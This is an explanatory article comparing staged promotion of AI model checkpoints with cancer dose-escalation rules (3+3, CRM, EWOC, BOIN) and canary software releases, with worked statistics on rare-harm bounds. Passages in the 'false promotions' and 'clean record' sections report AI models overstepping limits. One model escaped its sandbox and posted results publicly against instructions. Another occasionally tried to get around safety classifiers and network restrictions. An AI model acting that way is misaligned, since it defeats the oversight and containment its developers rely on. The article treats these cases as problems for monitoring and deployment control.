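# Stepwise promotion rules for new AI model checkpoints: lessons from dose-escalation trials and staged software rollouts

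## What it means to promote a checkpoint

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the model along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a file of numerical weights that engineers can load and run as a model. The developer saves more checkpoints after the main training run, while tuning the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic calls its copies "snapshots", and its *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview also mentions a "helpful only" version, without safeguards, that the company uses in some tests. Most checkpoints are never used for real work, but a few become candidates to replace the incumbent, the checkpoint that already answers customers, writes the company's code or does another job people trust it to do.

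Promoting a candidate means moving it to the next stage of use. At the last stage, it does all of the incumbent's work. A lab must decide whether to promote each new candidate, and medical researchers and software engineers have made similar decisions for much longer. In dose escalation, cancer researchers give a new drug to small groups of patients at rising doses. In a canary release, a web company sends a small share of live traffic to a new version of its software and compares the results with those of the old one. People in both fields write down beforehand which results would lead them to continue, wait or stop.

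### The stages

Labs divide the path to public release differently, but it usually has four stages. Staff first run the checkpoint on prepared tasks in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. Next, the company's employees give it real work. Then a limited group of outsiders gets access, followed by the general public.

Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, went through three of the four stages. Anthropic opened an early version to internal use on 24 February 2026, gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work in April, and decided against general release. Google took Gemini 4 Argon through the last two stages in about two weeks. Zorz (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, that the model went first to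 a set of trusted cyber defenders, with paying developers and top-tier subscribers next. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. In the consumer app, though, the general release was limited to two tiers of paying subscribers, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026).

Internal use may not be a low-risk stage, even though only staff take part. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or change its production systems, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an internal research system might be able to do both. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) adds a use with further-reaching effects, in which a company has its most capable models design, train or improve the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose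 About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes defining internal deployment by such privileged tasks, whether or not the public can use the same model. These tasks are a better guide for a promotion decision than the number of users, because two hundred engineers who let a candidate maintain their infrastructure may give it more room to do damage than two million people who ask it for recipes.

### Capability and exposure

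A model's capability and its exposure can each increase in steps. Capability is what the model is able to do. Exposure is how much it can affect, which depends on the number of its users and tasks, its permissions and its tools. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms that differed in exposure. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with added safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic therefore allowed the wider range of tasks only for the smaller group of users.

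Dose-escalation trials and canary releases increase different things. A dose-escalation trial raises the dose while keeping the groups of patients small, so it is closer to testing a series of increasingly capable models, each on a few users. A canary release raises the share of traffic that goes to the same new software, which matches releasing one candidate to more users. A lab does both, because each candidate is more capable than the incumbent and then reaches more users in stages. Arguments about which comparison suits AI often go wrong because one side is thinking about increases in capability and the other about increases in exposure.

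The phrase "staged release" became current in AI with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and built in four sizes. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media, so it published the smallest first. That version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months left time to analyse risks between releases, and that findings from the smaller models could inform decisions on the larger ones. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the models, some with access to sizes that OpenAI had not yet published.

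OpenAI increased capability in steps here. Exposure went almost at once from a few partners to anybody with a computer, because OpenAI published the weights, which it could not recall once people had copied them. The scheme also relied on inferences from weaker models to stronger ones, and data supported some of those inferences. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 for the three larger sizes. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model.

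Today most discussion of staged release concerns giving one model to a growing group of users. Fortune (2025) described the related term "staged deployment" as release to a small group of internal testers first and a larger set of users later. This approach became possible because companies now mostly keep the weights and sell access over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to Toby Shevlane, who named it structured access. The developer offers the model through an interface that it controls, so it can monitor use and revoke access. For example, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launch to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. This control lasts only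 while the weights remain private. Stability AI tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that they leaked after 12 days.

Widening access to the same model requires guessing how different users will behave, though not how a stronger model will. Google's cyber defenders received Argon without its cyber guardrails and had every reason to use it well. Their experience is good evidence of the model's skill but weak evidence of what happens when a criminal uses the guarded version.

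### False promotions and false holds

A lab can make two kinds of error when it decides whether to promote a candidate. It can promote one whose true rate of harm is above the limit the lab has accepted (a false promotion), or hold back one whose true rate is within that limit (a false hold). The lab has to infer the true rate because it sees only a sample of the candidate's behaviour.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that year in which OpenAI faced both dangers. The company had given staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model did things that the existing tests had not caught, so the early access was partly a false promotion. In one evaluation, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted its results to a public website, despite instructions to share them only on the company's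 chat system. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that can halt a session, and then restored limited access. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and the company has since been tuning it to reduce needless interruptions, which are false holds on a small scale.

A false hold also causes harm, because the incumbent stays in use with whatever faults it has. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did better on several measures of alignment than three of the company's earlier models. A lab that waits in that position leaves work with checkpoints it considers less safe. Delay also keeps a useful tool from people who need it. According to Zorz, Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier models had missed. When Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, O'Brien quoted the security expert Alex Stamos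 as saying that almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. If Stamos was right, the government had imposed a false hold.

A lab can avoid all false promotions by never promoting a checkpoint, or all false holds by promoting every one, so a promotion rule can't be judged by its rate of one error alone. Statisticians use the term "operating characteristics" for how often a rule leads to each error, and how many people or tasks it exposes to the candidate along the way, at each true rate of harm the candidate might have.

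The accepted limit can be a fixed number or set relative to the incumbent. For a relative limit, the lab needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss relative to the incumbent that it will accept. If the incumbent causes harm in 2 of every 100,000 tasks and the margin is 0.5 per 100,000, a candidate passes when the lab can show that the candidate's rate is below 2.5 per 100,000.

A stopping rule is a condition, written in advance, that halts or reverses the escalation. OpenAI set something close to one for GPT-2 in August 2019, when it planned to release the largest model within months but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million model, could change this. It attached no numbers to that condition. It also said that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. By November, OpenAI's own detector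 had reached about 95%, and its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI still released the model, citing among other things the lack of strong evidence of misuse. That may well have been the right decision, and other groups had published larger models by then. But the August statement doesn't make clear whether the November findings met its condition, and no one can calculate the operating characteristics of a rule that leaves this open.

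### What a clean record proves

If a candidate has completed n tasks without a harmful act, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of harm is the rate at which such a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. If each task carries the same probability p of harm, and the tasks are independent, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is close to 3/n.

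This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications to use it for series of more than 30 patients. They credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on what can be concluded when nothing goes wrong. After 300 clean trials, the rate may still be 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials (299,572 without the approximation).

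Labs have to measure very low rates of misbehavior. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to reach a service illegitimately. It put the frequency below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. A test of 3,000 tasks would have about a three in four chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

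A report of zero events therefore means little without the number of trials. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to its long-running model. The bound would be 1 in 1,000 if staff ran 3,000 sessions in that time and 1 in 100,000 if they ran 300,000, but OpenAI gave no count. The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other, so 300,000 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300,000.

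The rule of three also yields a simple promotion rule, to promote after n clean trials and hold at the first harm. Its operating characteristics follow from the same formula. With an accepted limit of 1 harm in 100,000 tasks, they are:

| True rate of harm | Chance of promotion, n = 30,000 | Chance of promotion, n = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 74% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 86% | 22% |
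| 1 in 100,000 (the limit) | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | practically nil |

With 30,000 trials, the lab promotes a candidate whose harm rate is twice the limit more often than not. With 300,000 trials, it almost never does, but it holds back 78% of candidates whose harm rate is half the limit and 26% of those at a tenth of the limit. Allowing one harm and lengthening the test to about 474,000 trials reduces that 26% to 8%, while keeping the chance of passing a candidate at the limit at 5%.

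The rule is a poor way to compare two checkpoints. An incumbent with three million clean tasks has a bound of 1 in a million, and a candidate with 30,000 has a bound of 1 in 10,000, though neither has done any harm. The bounds differ a hundredfold only because the incumbent has completed more tasks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns against such comparisons because each bound is pessimistic, and the pessimism compounds when people combine them.

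Collecting enough trials also takes time. A service with a million conversations a day produces 300,000 trials in about seven hours, but an internal tool that handles 1,000 tasks a day needs 300 days, by which time the lab will have newer candidates waiting. Real use supplies trials fastest when exposure is already wide, but the lab would most like to have the answer before then. Stepwise promotion eases this difficulty because a weak bound is enough for a small stage. After n clean tasks, the harm rate is probably below 3/n, so a next stage of m tasks should bring no more than about 3m/n harms on average. That limit is three harms if each stage is as large as all the clean experience before it, and thirty if each stage is ten times as large as that experience.

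## The 3+3 rule in cancer drug trials

Cancer researchers have raised drug doses in small stages on weak evidence for more than half a century. A phase I trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people. In cancer, its main aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose whose rate of severe side effects stays within a set target. Most phase I cancer trials have used the 3+3 rule to decide when to raise the dose. The rule depends only on how many patients in a group of three or six have severe side effects, so anyone can work out its error rates by hand.

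### The patients and the doses

Phase I trials in most other fields of medicine enrol healthy volunteers. Many cancer drugs are too toxic for that, so the participants are people with advanced cancer, often after standard treatment has stopped working. A trial typically enrols a few dozen people at most. That number depends more on money, time and the supply of patients than on any statistical goal, according to *The current design of oncology phase I clinical trials*.

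Before the trial starts, the researchers list the side effects that will count as dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). In *A Phase I study of pazopanib in combination with gemcitabine in patients with advanced solid tumors*, the list included a platelet count below 25,000, severe anaemia and a treatment delay of more than three weeks. Doctors usually count only DLTs in the first treatment cycle, which often lasts about three weeks. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) reports that the highest DLT rate they will accept is typically between 20% and 33%. Such a high limit makes sense only because the disease is often fatal and because older cancer drugs tend to work best near the highest dose patients can tolerate.

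The first dose comes from animal studies. *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* (Jessen, Cornwell and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual choice as one-tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10% of rodents, or one-sixth of the highest dose that is not severely toxic in a non-rodent species, scaled to the human body. The paper cites a review of 59 approved drugs in which 58 of the first trials began below the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

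The researchers also fix the later doses in advance. Traditionally, the first step doubles the dose and the next ones add 67%, 50%, 40% and then about a third, so a trial that starts at 100 units goes on to 200, 334, 501, 701 and so on. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline S9 on nonclinical evaluation for anticancer pharmaceuticals* (2010) advises smaller steps if severe toxicity rose steeply with dose in animals, or if it appeared without earlier warning signs.

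### The algorithm

Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace the 3+3 rule to a clinical pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972. In its standard form it runs as follows:

1. Three patients receive the starting dose, and doctors watch them through the first cycle.
2. If none of the three has a DLT, three new patients receive the next dose up.
3. If one of the three has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose. If none of these three has a DLT, the trial moves up. If any of them does, escalation stops.
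4. If two or three of the first three patients have a DLT, escalation stops at once.
5. The researchers take the dose below the one that stopped the trial as the MTD.

Under these rules, a dose can become the MTD after only three patients have taken it, but a common variant requires six. When a dose fails and only three patients have taken the dose below it, the researchers treat three more at that lower dose. The lower dose becomes the MTD if no more than one of the six has a DLT. Otherwise, the researchers go down another dose and repeat the process.

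### The chance of moving up

Let p be the true DLT rate at a dose, and let q = 1 − p be the chance that a patient escapes a DLT. The trial can move past the dose in two ways. All three patients may escape, which has probability q³. Or exactly one of the three may have a DLT, with probability 3pq² (the 3 is there because it could be any of them), after which all three extra patients must escape, with probability q³. Adding the two gives

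chance of moving up = q³ + 3pq⁵

| True DLT rate at the dose | Chance of moving up | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 20% | 71% | 29% |
| 30% | 49% | 51% |
| 40% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 83% |

The 3+3 rule is as likely to escalate as to stop at a dose whose true rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is 29.7%. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016) call this rate the tipping point in *AplusB*. The dose the rule is most likely to select has a true DLT rate of 29.7% or less, although doctors often assume that the rule finds the dose at which a third of patients have a DLT.

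Under the 3+3 rule, the chance of moving to a higher dose falls only gradually as the true DLT rate rises past the limit, because six patients provide little information about that rate. A better rule would have a sharper drop around the limit. If one patient in six has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 64%. If two in six do, it runs from 4% to 78%. The trial moves to a higher dose after the first result and stops escalating after the second, even though most of the true rates consistent with one result are also consistent with the other.

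### A ladder of four doses

A trial is a series of these decisions, so the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of the decisions that lead to it. Wheeler and colleagues give an example with four doses whose true DLT rates are 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%. The trial reaches the fourth dose only if it moves past the first three, which has a probability of 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.434 = 0.383. The second dose becomes the MTD if the trial reaches the third and stops there, which has a probability of 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.566 = 0.499.

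| Dose | True DLT rate | Chance of reaching it | Chance of then moving past it | Chance that it becomes the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 97% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 97% | 91% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 60% | 38% | 8% | 3% |

In the remaining 3% of trials, the first dose fails and the researchers have no dose to recommend. On average a trial treats about 12 patients, of whom two or three have a DLT.

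If the accepted toxicity limit is 33%, the third dose is correct, but the trial selects it only 35% of the time and selects a lower dose or none 62% of the time. If the limit is 20%, the second dose is correct, and the trial selects a dose that is too toxic 38% of the time. There is also a 38% chance that at least three people receive the fourth dose, which harms most people who take it.

A trial with more dose levels is more likely to stop too low, because each level is another chance to stop by bad luck. If five consecutive doses each have a true DLT rate of 10%, the trial has a 39% chance of stopping before passing all five. Researchers can't use good results from lower doses to correct for this, because the rule uses only the counts at the current dose.

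The rule offers almost no protection against rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 100 at some dose, the trial will move past that dose 99.9% of the time. Even if 14 patients took that dose, there would be an 87% chance that none died. Lowering the tipping point from 30% to 1% would require cohorts of about 100 patients instead of three. For a checkpoint with a limit of 1 harm in 100,000 tasks, each cohort would need about 100,000 tasks.

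### Why doctors kept using it

Statisticians have criticised the 3+3 rule for decades, but doctors have mostly kept using it. According to Jaki and colleagues, 96.7% of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used the rule. In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (2024), Li, Zhou and Yan found it in about 74% of those published from 2020 to 2022. Its use may now be declining. In *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (2026), Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues cite a review of company-sponsored protocols from 2021 to 2024, in which 40% used the rule and 32% used a newer design called BOIN.

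The 3+3 rule is attractive mainly because it is simple. A doctor can explain it to a patient or an ethics committee in a minute, and nobody needs software or a statistician to apply it. In *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, Love, Brown and colleagues (2017) surveyed 79 clinicians, statisticians and other trial staff about what kept them from using the alternatives. The most common barriers were lack of training (57%), lead investigators' preference for 3+3 (53%) and too few resources to design a study before funding arrives (50%). Love and colleagues also describe doctors who see newer designs as a black box, and who already combine the 3+3 counts informally with what they know from lower doses and earlier trials.

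That last habit matters in defending the rule, because calculations like those above assume that doctors follow it mechanically. *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?* (2021) presents a related argument that most of the evidence against 3+3 comes from simulations, and that investigators doubt another design would have changed the dose in a real trial. Li and colleagues, who favour wider use of newer designs, still judge that 3+3 has "functioned well in the real world". Their review counted designs, patients and side effects, but didn't check whether the recommended doses turned out to be right.

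The 3+3 rule is only partly safe. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 41 real 3+3 trials in which about 20% of patients received too high a dose and about 45% received too low a dose. A dose too weak to work also harms someone with advanced cancer.

### Larger cohorts and faster starts

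The 3+3 rule is one of what statisticians call A+B designs, which treat A patients and add B more at the same dose if the first result is unclear. In the 2+4 version, the trial moves to the next dose if neither of the first two patients has a DLT, or if only one of six does. The 4+4 and 5+5 versions that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied allow up to two DLTs among eight or ten patients. The 3+3+3 version adds a third group of three when two of the first six patients have a DLT, and moves up if the total stays at two.

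Accelerated titration speeds up the early steps by giving each dose to only one patient until someone has a DLT. The trial then follows the 3+3 rule.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of each rule on three sets of true DLT rates. The table gives their results for the middle set, in which the first four doses had rates of 1%, 6%, 20% and 42%, and the third dose was the correct one to select.

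| Rule | Right dose | Too low | Too high | Average number of patients | Share of patients given too high a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 49% | 32% | 19% | 14 | 23% |
| 3+3 with stepping down | 51% | 36% | 13% | 17 | 21% |
| 2+4 | 46% | 24% | 30% | 12 | 32% |
| 3+3+3 | 54% | 22% | 24% | 16 | 27% |
| 4+4 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 22 | 28% |
| 5+5 | 58% | 31% | 11% | 26 | 21% |
| Accelerated titration | 36% | 16% | 48% | 8 | 47% |

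The 2+4 rule uses two fewer patients per trial than 3+3 but recommends toxic doses more often, because two patients without a DLT are enough to move up. At a true DLT rate of 40%, it moves up 42% of the time, against 31% for 3+3. The 5+5 rule moves past a dose with a 10% DLT rate slightly more often than 3+3 does (93% against 91%) and past one with a 40% rate much less often (19% against 31%), but it needs nearly twice as many patients. Allowing a trial to step down to a lower dose mostly reduces one of these errors while increasing the other.

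The spacing between doses matters even more than the choice of rule. When the dose above the right one had a DLT rate of 71%, the 3+3 rule selected the right dose 68% of the time. When that rate was 34%, the 3+3 rule selected the right dose only 37% of the time, and the 5+5 rule only 45%.

The table shows the risks of accelerated titration but somewhat understates its benefits, because the simulated ladder began only two steps below the right dose and left little time to save. When Ananthakrishnan and colleagues started three steps lower, on the set with the widest gap above the right dose, a typical 3+3 trial needed 21 patients and gave 71% of them too low a dose. Accelerated titration needed nine patients and gave 53% of them too low a dose.

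Their version also slows down only after a full DLT, whereas the original designs, as Le Tourneau and colleagues describe them, slow down after two moderate side effects. The trial in *Phase I dose-finding study of cabazitaxel administered weekly in patients with advanced solid tumours* was more cautious still. It allowed the dose to double after each patient, but one milder side effect in the first cycle was enough to bring in at least three patients at that dose and cut the next dose increase to 40%.

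### The assumptions behind the rule

The rule works only if toxicity rises with dose. Otherwise, a result at one dose doesn't show whether lower doses are safe or higher ones toxic. Choosing the highest tolerable dose also assumes that benefit rises with dose. That was reasonable for the chemotherapy drugs of the 1970s, which kill dividing cells, but many newer drugs act on a specific molecule and may reach their full effect well below the MTD. The first trial of the leukaemia drug imatinib tested 14 dose levels in 83 patients, and its researchers stopped because of drug levels in the blood, not toxicity. In Li and colleagues' sample, 48% of escalation trials never reached the MTD. AACR's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* (2025) objects that 3+3 still puts toxicity first for drugs that don't need to be toxic to work.

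The rule can also only take account of harm that appears before the next dose decision. If it counts only the first cycle, it misses a DLT in the third month of treatment. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* notes that the newer drugs, which patients take for longer, may cause such late effects. Le Tourneau and colleagues add that, whatever the trial's design, most patients with advanced cancer leave too early for doctors to observe slow or cumulative damage.

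The formula treats patients at the same dose as independent and equally likely to have a DLT. If some are much frailer than others, a trial can move to a higher dose after three robust patients tolerate the current one, even though the current dose would harm many later patients. Trial patients should also resemble the people who will take the drug afterwards, and Jaki and colleagues warn that they may not.

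Researchers must be willing to accept the harm patients suffer during the search for the dose limit. They reduce it by starting with a low dose, and the European guideline calls for them to assess from animal studies whether patients are likely to recover from serious effects. In the rodent studies that Jessen and colleagues collected, the dose-limiting damage healed completely in 58% of cases and partly in another 17%.

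Finally, the accepted rate has to be near 20%, because the rule's cohort sizes and cut-offs correspond to that rate. When Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set the target at 10%, 3+3 chose the right dose in 27% of simulated trials, compared with about 43% for a 5+5 rule with cut-offs designed for that target.

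## Dose rules that learn from all the data

Since 1990, statisticians have proposed replacing the 3+3 rule with designs in which researchers set a target DLT rate before the trial starts. The continual reassessment method fits a curve to the results from every dose. Escalation with overdose control uses a similar curve but limits the chance of giving too high a dose. The Bayesian optimal interval design replaces the curve with a table that a doctor can read at the bedside.

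### The continual reassessment method

Researchers using the continual reassessment method (CRM) start by guessing the DLT rate at each dose, and these guesses are called the skeleton. In a common version of the method, they assume that the true rate at each dose is pᵃ, where p is the guess for that dose and a is an unknown positive number that is the same for all doses. If a is 1, the guesses are right. If a is 2, every dose is safer than expected, and a guess of 25% becomes a rate of about 6%. If a is 0.5, every dose is more toxic than expected, and the same guess becomes 50%. Because every rate depends on a, a result at any dose changes the estimates for all of them.

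The value of a is uncertain, so the researchers give each possible value a starting probability, the prior. After each patient, they multiply the probability of each value by how likely the patient's outcome would be if that value were correct. This likelihood is the DLT rate at the patient's dose if the patient had a DLT, and one minus that rate if not. They then rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The next patient receives the dose whose estimated DLT rate, averaged over the posterior, is closest to the target.

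Brock's *trialr* (2019), a guide to a software package for such trials, uses a textbook example with five doses, guessed DLT rates of 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55%, and a target of 25%. Five patients have finished. Two took dose 3 and one took dose 4, all without a DLT. The other two took dose 5, and one of them had a DLT. The software considers a continuous range of curves, but three values of a are enough to do the arithmetic by hand. Suppose 0.5, 1 and 2 start out equally likely. If a is 1, the chance of these five results is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.084. The chance is 0.018 if a is 0.5 and 0.156 if a is 2. Dividing each by their sum gives the posterior probabilities in the last row of the table.

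| Dose | Rate if a = 0.5 | Rate if a = 1 | Rate if a = 2 | Average after five patients | Chance that the rate is above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.3% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 12% | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 15% | 7% |
| 4 | 63% | 40% | 16% | 27% | 39% |
| 5 | 74% | 55% | 30% | 41% | 100% |
| Posterior probability | 6.9% | 32.5% | 60.6% | | |

Dose 4 has the estimated rate closest to the target, so the sixth patient receives it. Brock's full calculation, with a slightly different curve, gives 3.4%, 7.0%, 13.7%, 23.0% and 35.1% for the five doses and leads to the same choice. Some trials use a stricter rule and choose the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target without exceeding it. Under that rule, the three-value calculation would give dose 3, while Brock's would still give dose 4.

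The second patient in this example went straight from dose 3 to dose 5. The original method allows such jumps, which can be alarming. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a leukaemia trial of the drug ssHHT with five doses from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre a day. After three patients had taken the lowest dose without a DLT, the calculated next dose was the highest, a twelvefold increase. The doctors refused and gave 3 mg instead. One of the next three patients had a DLT, and the trial moved to 5 mg. It stopped after 18 patients, and 5 mg was declared the MTD. Four of the 12 people who took that dose had DLTs, matching the 33% target.

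Seeing no dose-limiting toxicity in three patients at a dose expected to be mild provides very little information about a dose twelve times as large. The jump came from assuming that one number governs the whole curve. Wheeler and colleagues therefore advise researchers never to skip an untested dose and to start no higher than their prior guess of the maximum tolerated dose. They also describe a requirement called coherence, under which the dose may not rise immediately after a patient has had a dose-limiting toxicity. They suggest ending the trial if there is a high chance, such as 90%, that even the lowest dose has a toxicity rate above the target.

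### Capping the chance of an overdose

The CRM chooses the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target, so it treats a rate five points too high the same as one five points too low. In the worked example, dose 4 has an average rate of 27% but a 39% chance of being above the target. Escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced in 1998, assigns the next patient the highest dose whose chance of exceeding the MTD is no greater than a set level, often 25%. In the example, this is dose 3, one step below the dose the CRM chooses with data from the same five patients.

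In the original form, the calculation produces a posterior distribution for the MTD. With a cap of α, the next dose is the α-quantile of that distribution, the point with probability α below it. If the drug comes only in fixed sizes, researchers can round down for safety or to the nearest size to explore faster, according to *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017). The ceritinib lung cancer trial described in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) gave each new patient the largest dose with less than a 25% chance that its DLT risk exceeded 33%. Some trials start with a strict cap and loosen it as data arrive. *Pharmacokinetic Measurements in Dose Finding Model Guided by Escalation with Overdose Control* (2024) cites a proof that EWOC is coherent, so it needs no extra rule against raising the dose after a DLT.

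For a lab deciding on a promotion, this kind of cap is more useful than a best estimate, because a candidate with little data can have a good average and still have a large chance of exceeding the accepted limit. But the model calculates the capped probability, so if the prior or the curve is badly wrong, the real chance of an overdose can be much higher than the cap.

### A table fixed in advance

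The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) does not fit a curve. Doctors compare the share of patients with a DLT at the current dose with two boundaries to decide whether to raise, keep or lower the dose. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the formulas for the boundaries. In these formulas, φ is the target rate, φ₁ is a rate low enough to call for a higher dose, and φ₂ is a rate high enough to call for a lower one. The usual choices are φ₁ = 0.6φ and φ₂ = 1.4φ, which are 18% and 42% for a target of 30%.

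The lower boundary is the observed share at which the data fit φ₁ and φ equally well. If y of n patients have a DLT, that happens when

φ₁ʸ(1 − φ₁)ⁿ⁻ʸ = φʸ(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ʸ

Taking logarithms and solving for y/n gives

λₑ = ln[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] ÷ ln[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))]

For a 30% target this is ln(0.82/0.70) ÷ ln(0.246/0.126) = 0.236. The same argument with φ and φ₂ gives the upper boundary:

λ_d = ln[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] ÷ ln[φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂))]

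which comes to 0.3585, usually printed as 0.358. The number of patients drops out of both formulas, so the same two boundaries apply throughout the trial. They minimise the chance of a wrong decision if the three rates are equally likely beforehand.

BOIN also has a rule for eliminating doses. Once at least three patients have taken a dose, the researchers calculate the probability that its true DLT rate is above the target, assuming all rates were equally likely at the start. If that probability exceeds 95%, the trial permanently drops that dose and every higher one. Three DLTs among six patients give a probability of 87%, so the trial steps down but may return to the dose later. Four among six give 97%, so the dose is eliminated. If the lowest dose is eliminated, the trial ends without an MTD.

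| Patients at the dose | Move up | Stay | Step down | Eliminate the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 DLTs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |

The first row looks much like the 3+3 rule. The two rules differ after two DLTs in six patients, when 3+3 stops escalating for good and BOIN treats more people at the same dose. Once the planned number of patients have taken part, the researchers smooth the observed DLT rates so that they never fall as the dose rises. For example, if one of three patients had a DLT at one dose and one of six at the next, both doses get a rate of two in nine. The MTD is the dose whose smoothed rate is closest to the target.

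The formulas also work for rare harms, but they need much larger groups. For a limit of 1 harm in 100,000 tasks, the boundaries are about 0.78 and 1.19 harms per 100,000. After 100,000 tasks, a lab would move up with no harms, stay with one and step down with two. The boundaries alone would also let it move up after three tasks without harm, so the protection has to come from the size of the group.

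The modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI), an older relative of BOIN, can keep a trial at a dose that is probably too toxic. It divides the possible DLT rates into three ranges, such as below 25%, 25% to 35%, and above 35%. It then scores each range by dividing its posterior probability by its width, and acts on the range with the highest score. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *A hybrid design for dose-finding oncology clinical trials* that, with a 30% target, the trial stays at a dose where three of six patients have had DLTs. The range above 35% holds 80% of the probability, but it is 0.65 wide, so it scores 1.23. The middle range holds only 13% but is 0.10 wide, so it scores higher, at 1.29. Liao and colleagues fix this by forcing a step down once the probability of an overdose reaches 75%.

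### Side effects that come late

All these rules depend on whether each patient had a DLT, which can take months to find out. Immunotherapy drugs, which act through the patient's immune system, often cause harm well after the usual 28-day first cycle. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites data on 576 melanoma patients taking nivolumab, in whom the median time to a side effect ranged from 5 weeks for the skin to 15 weeks for the kidneys. In 36 trials of targeted drugs reviewed by Postel-Vinay and colleagues, 57% of severe side effects came after the first cycle. Researchers can lengthen the observation period, but the trial may take years if they wait for every patient to finish it.

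Time-weighted designs give partial credit to patients still under observation. In TITE-CRM, the time-to-event version of the CRM, a patient who is halfway through follow-up without a DLT counts as half an observation. If a curve puts the DLT rate at that patient's dose at 40%, the patient's result so far multiplies the curve's likelihood by 1 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.8. A patient who finished without a DLT would multiply it by 0.6, so the unfinished result is weaker evidence of safety and changes the estimate less.

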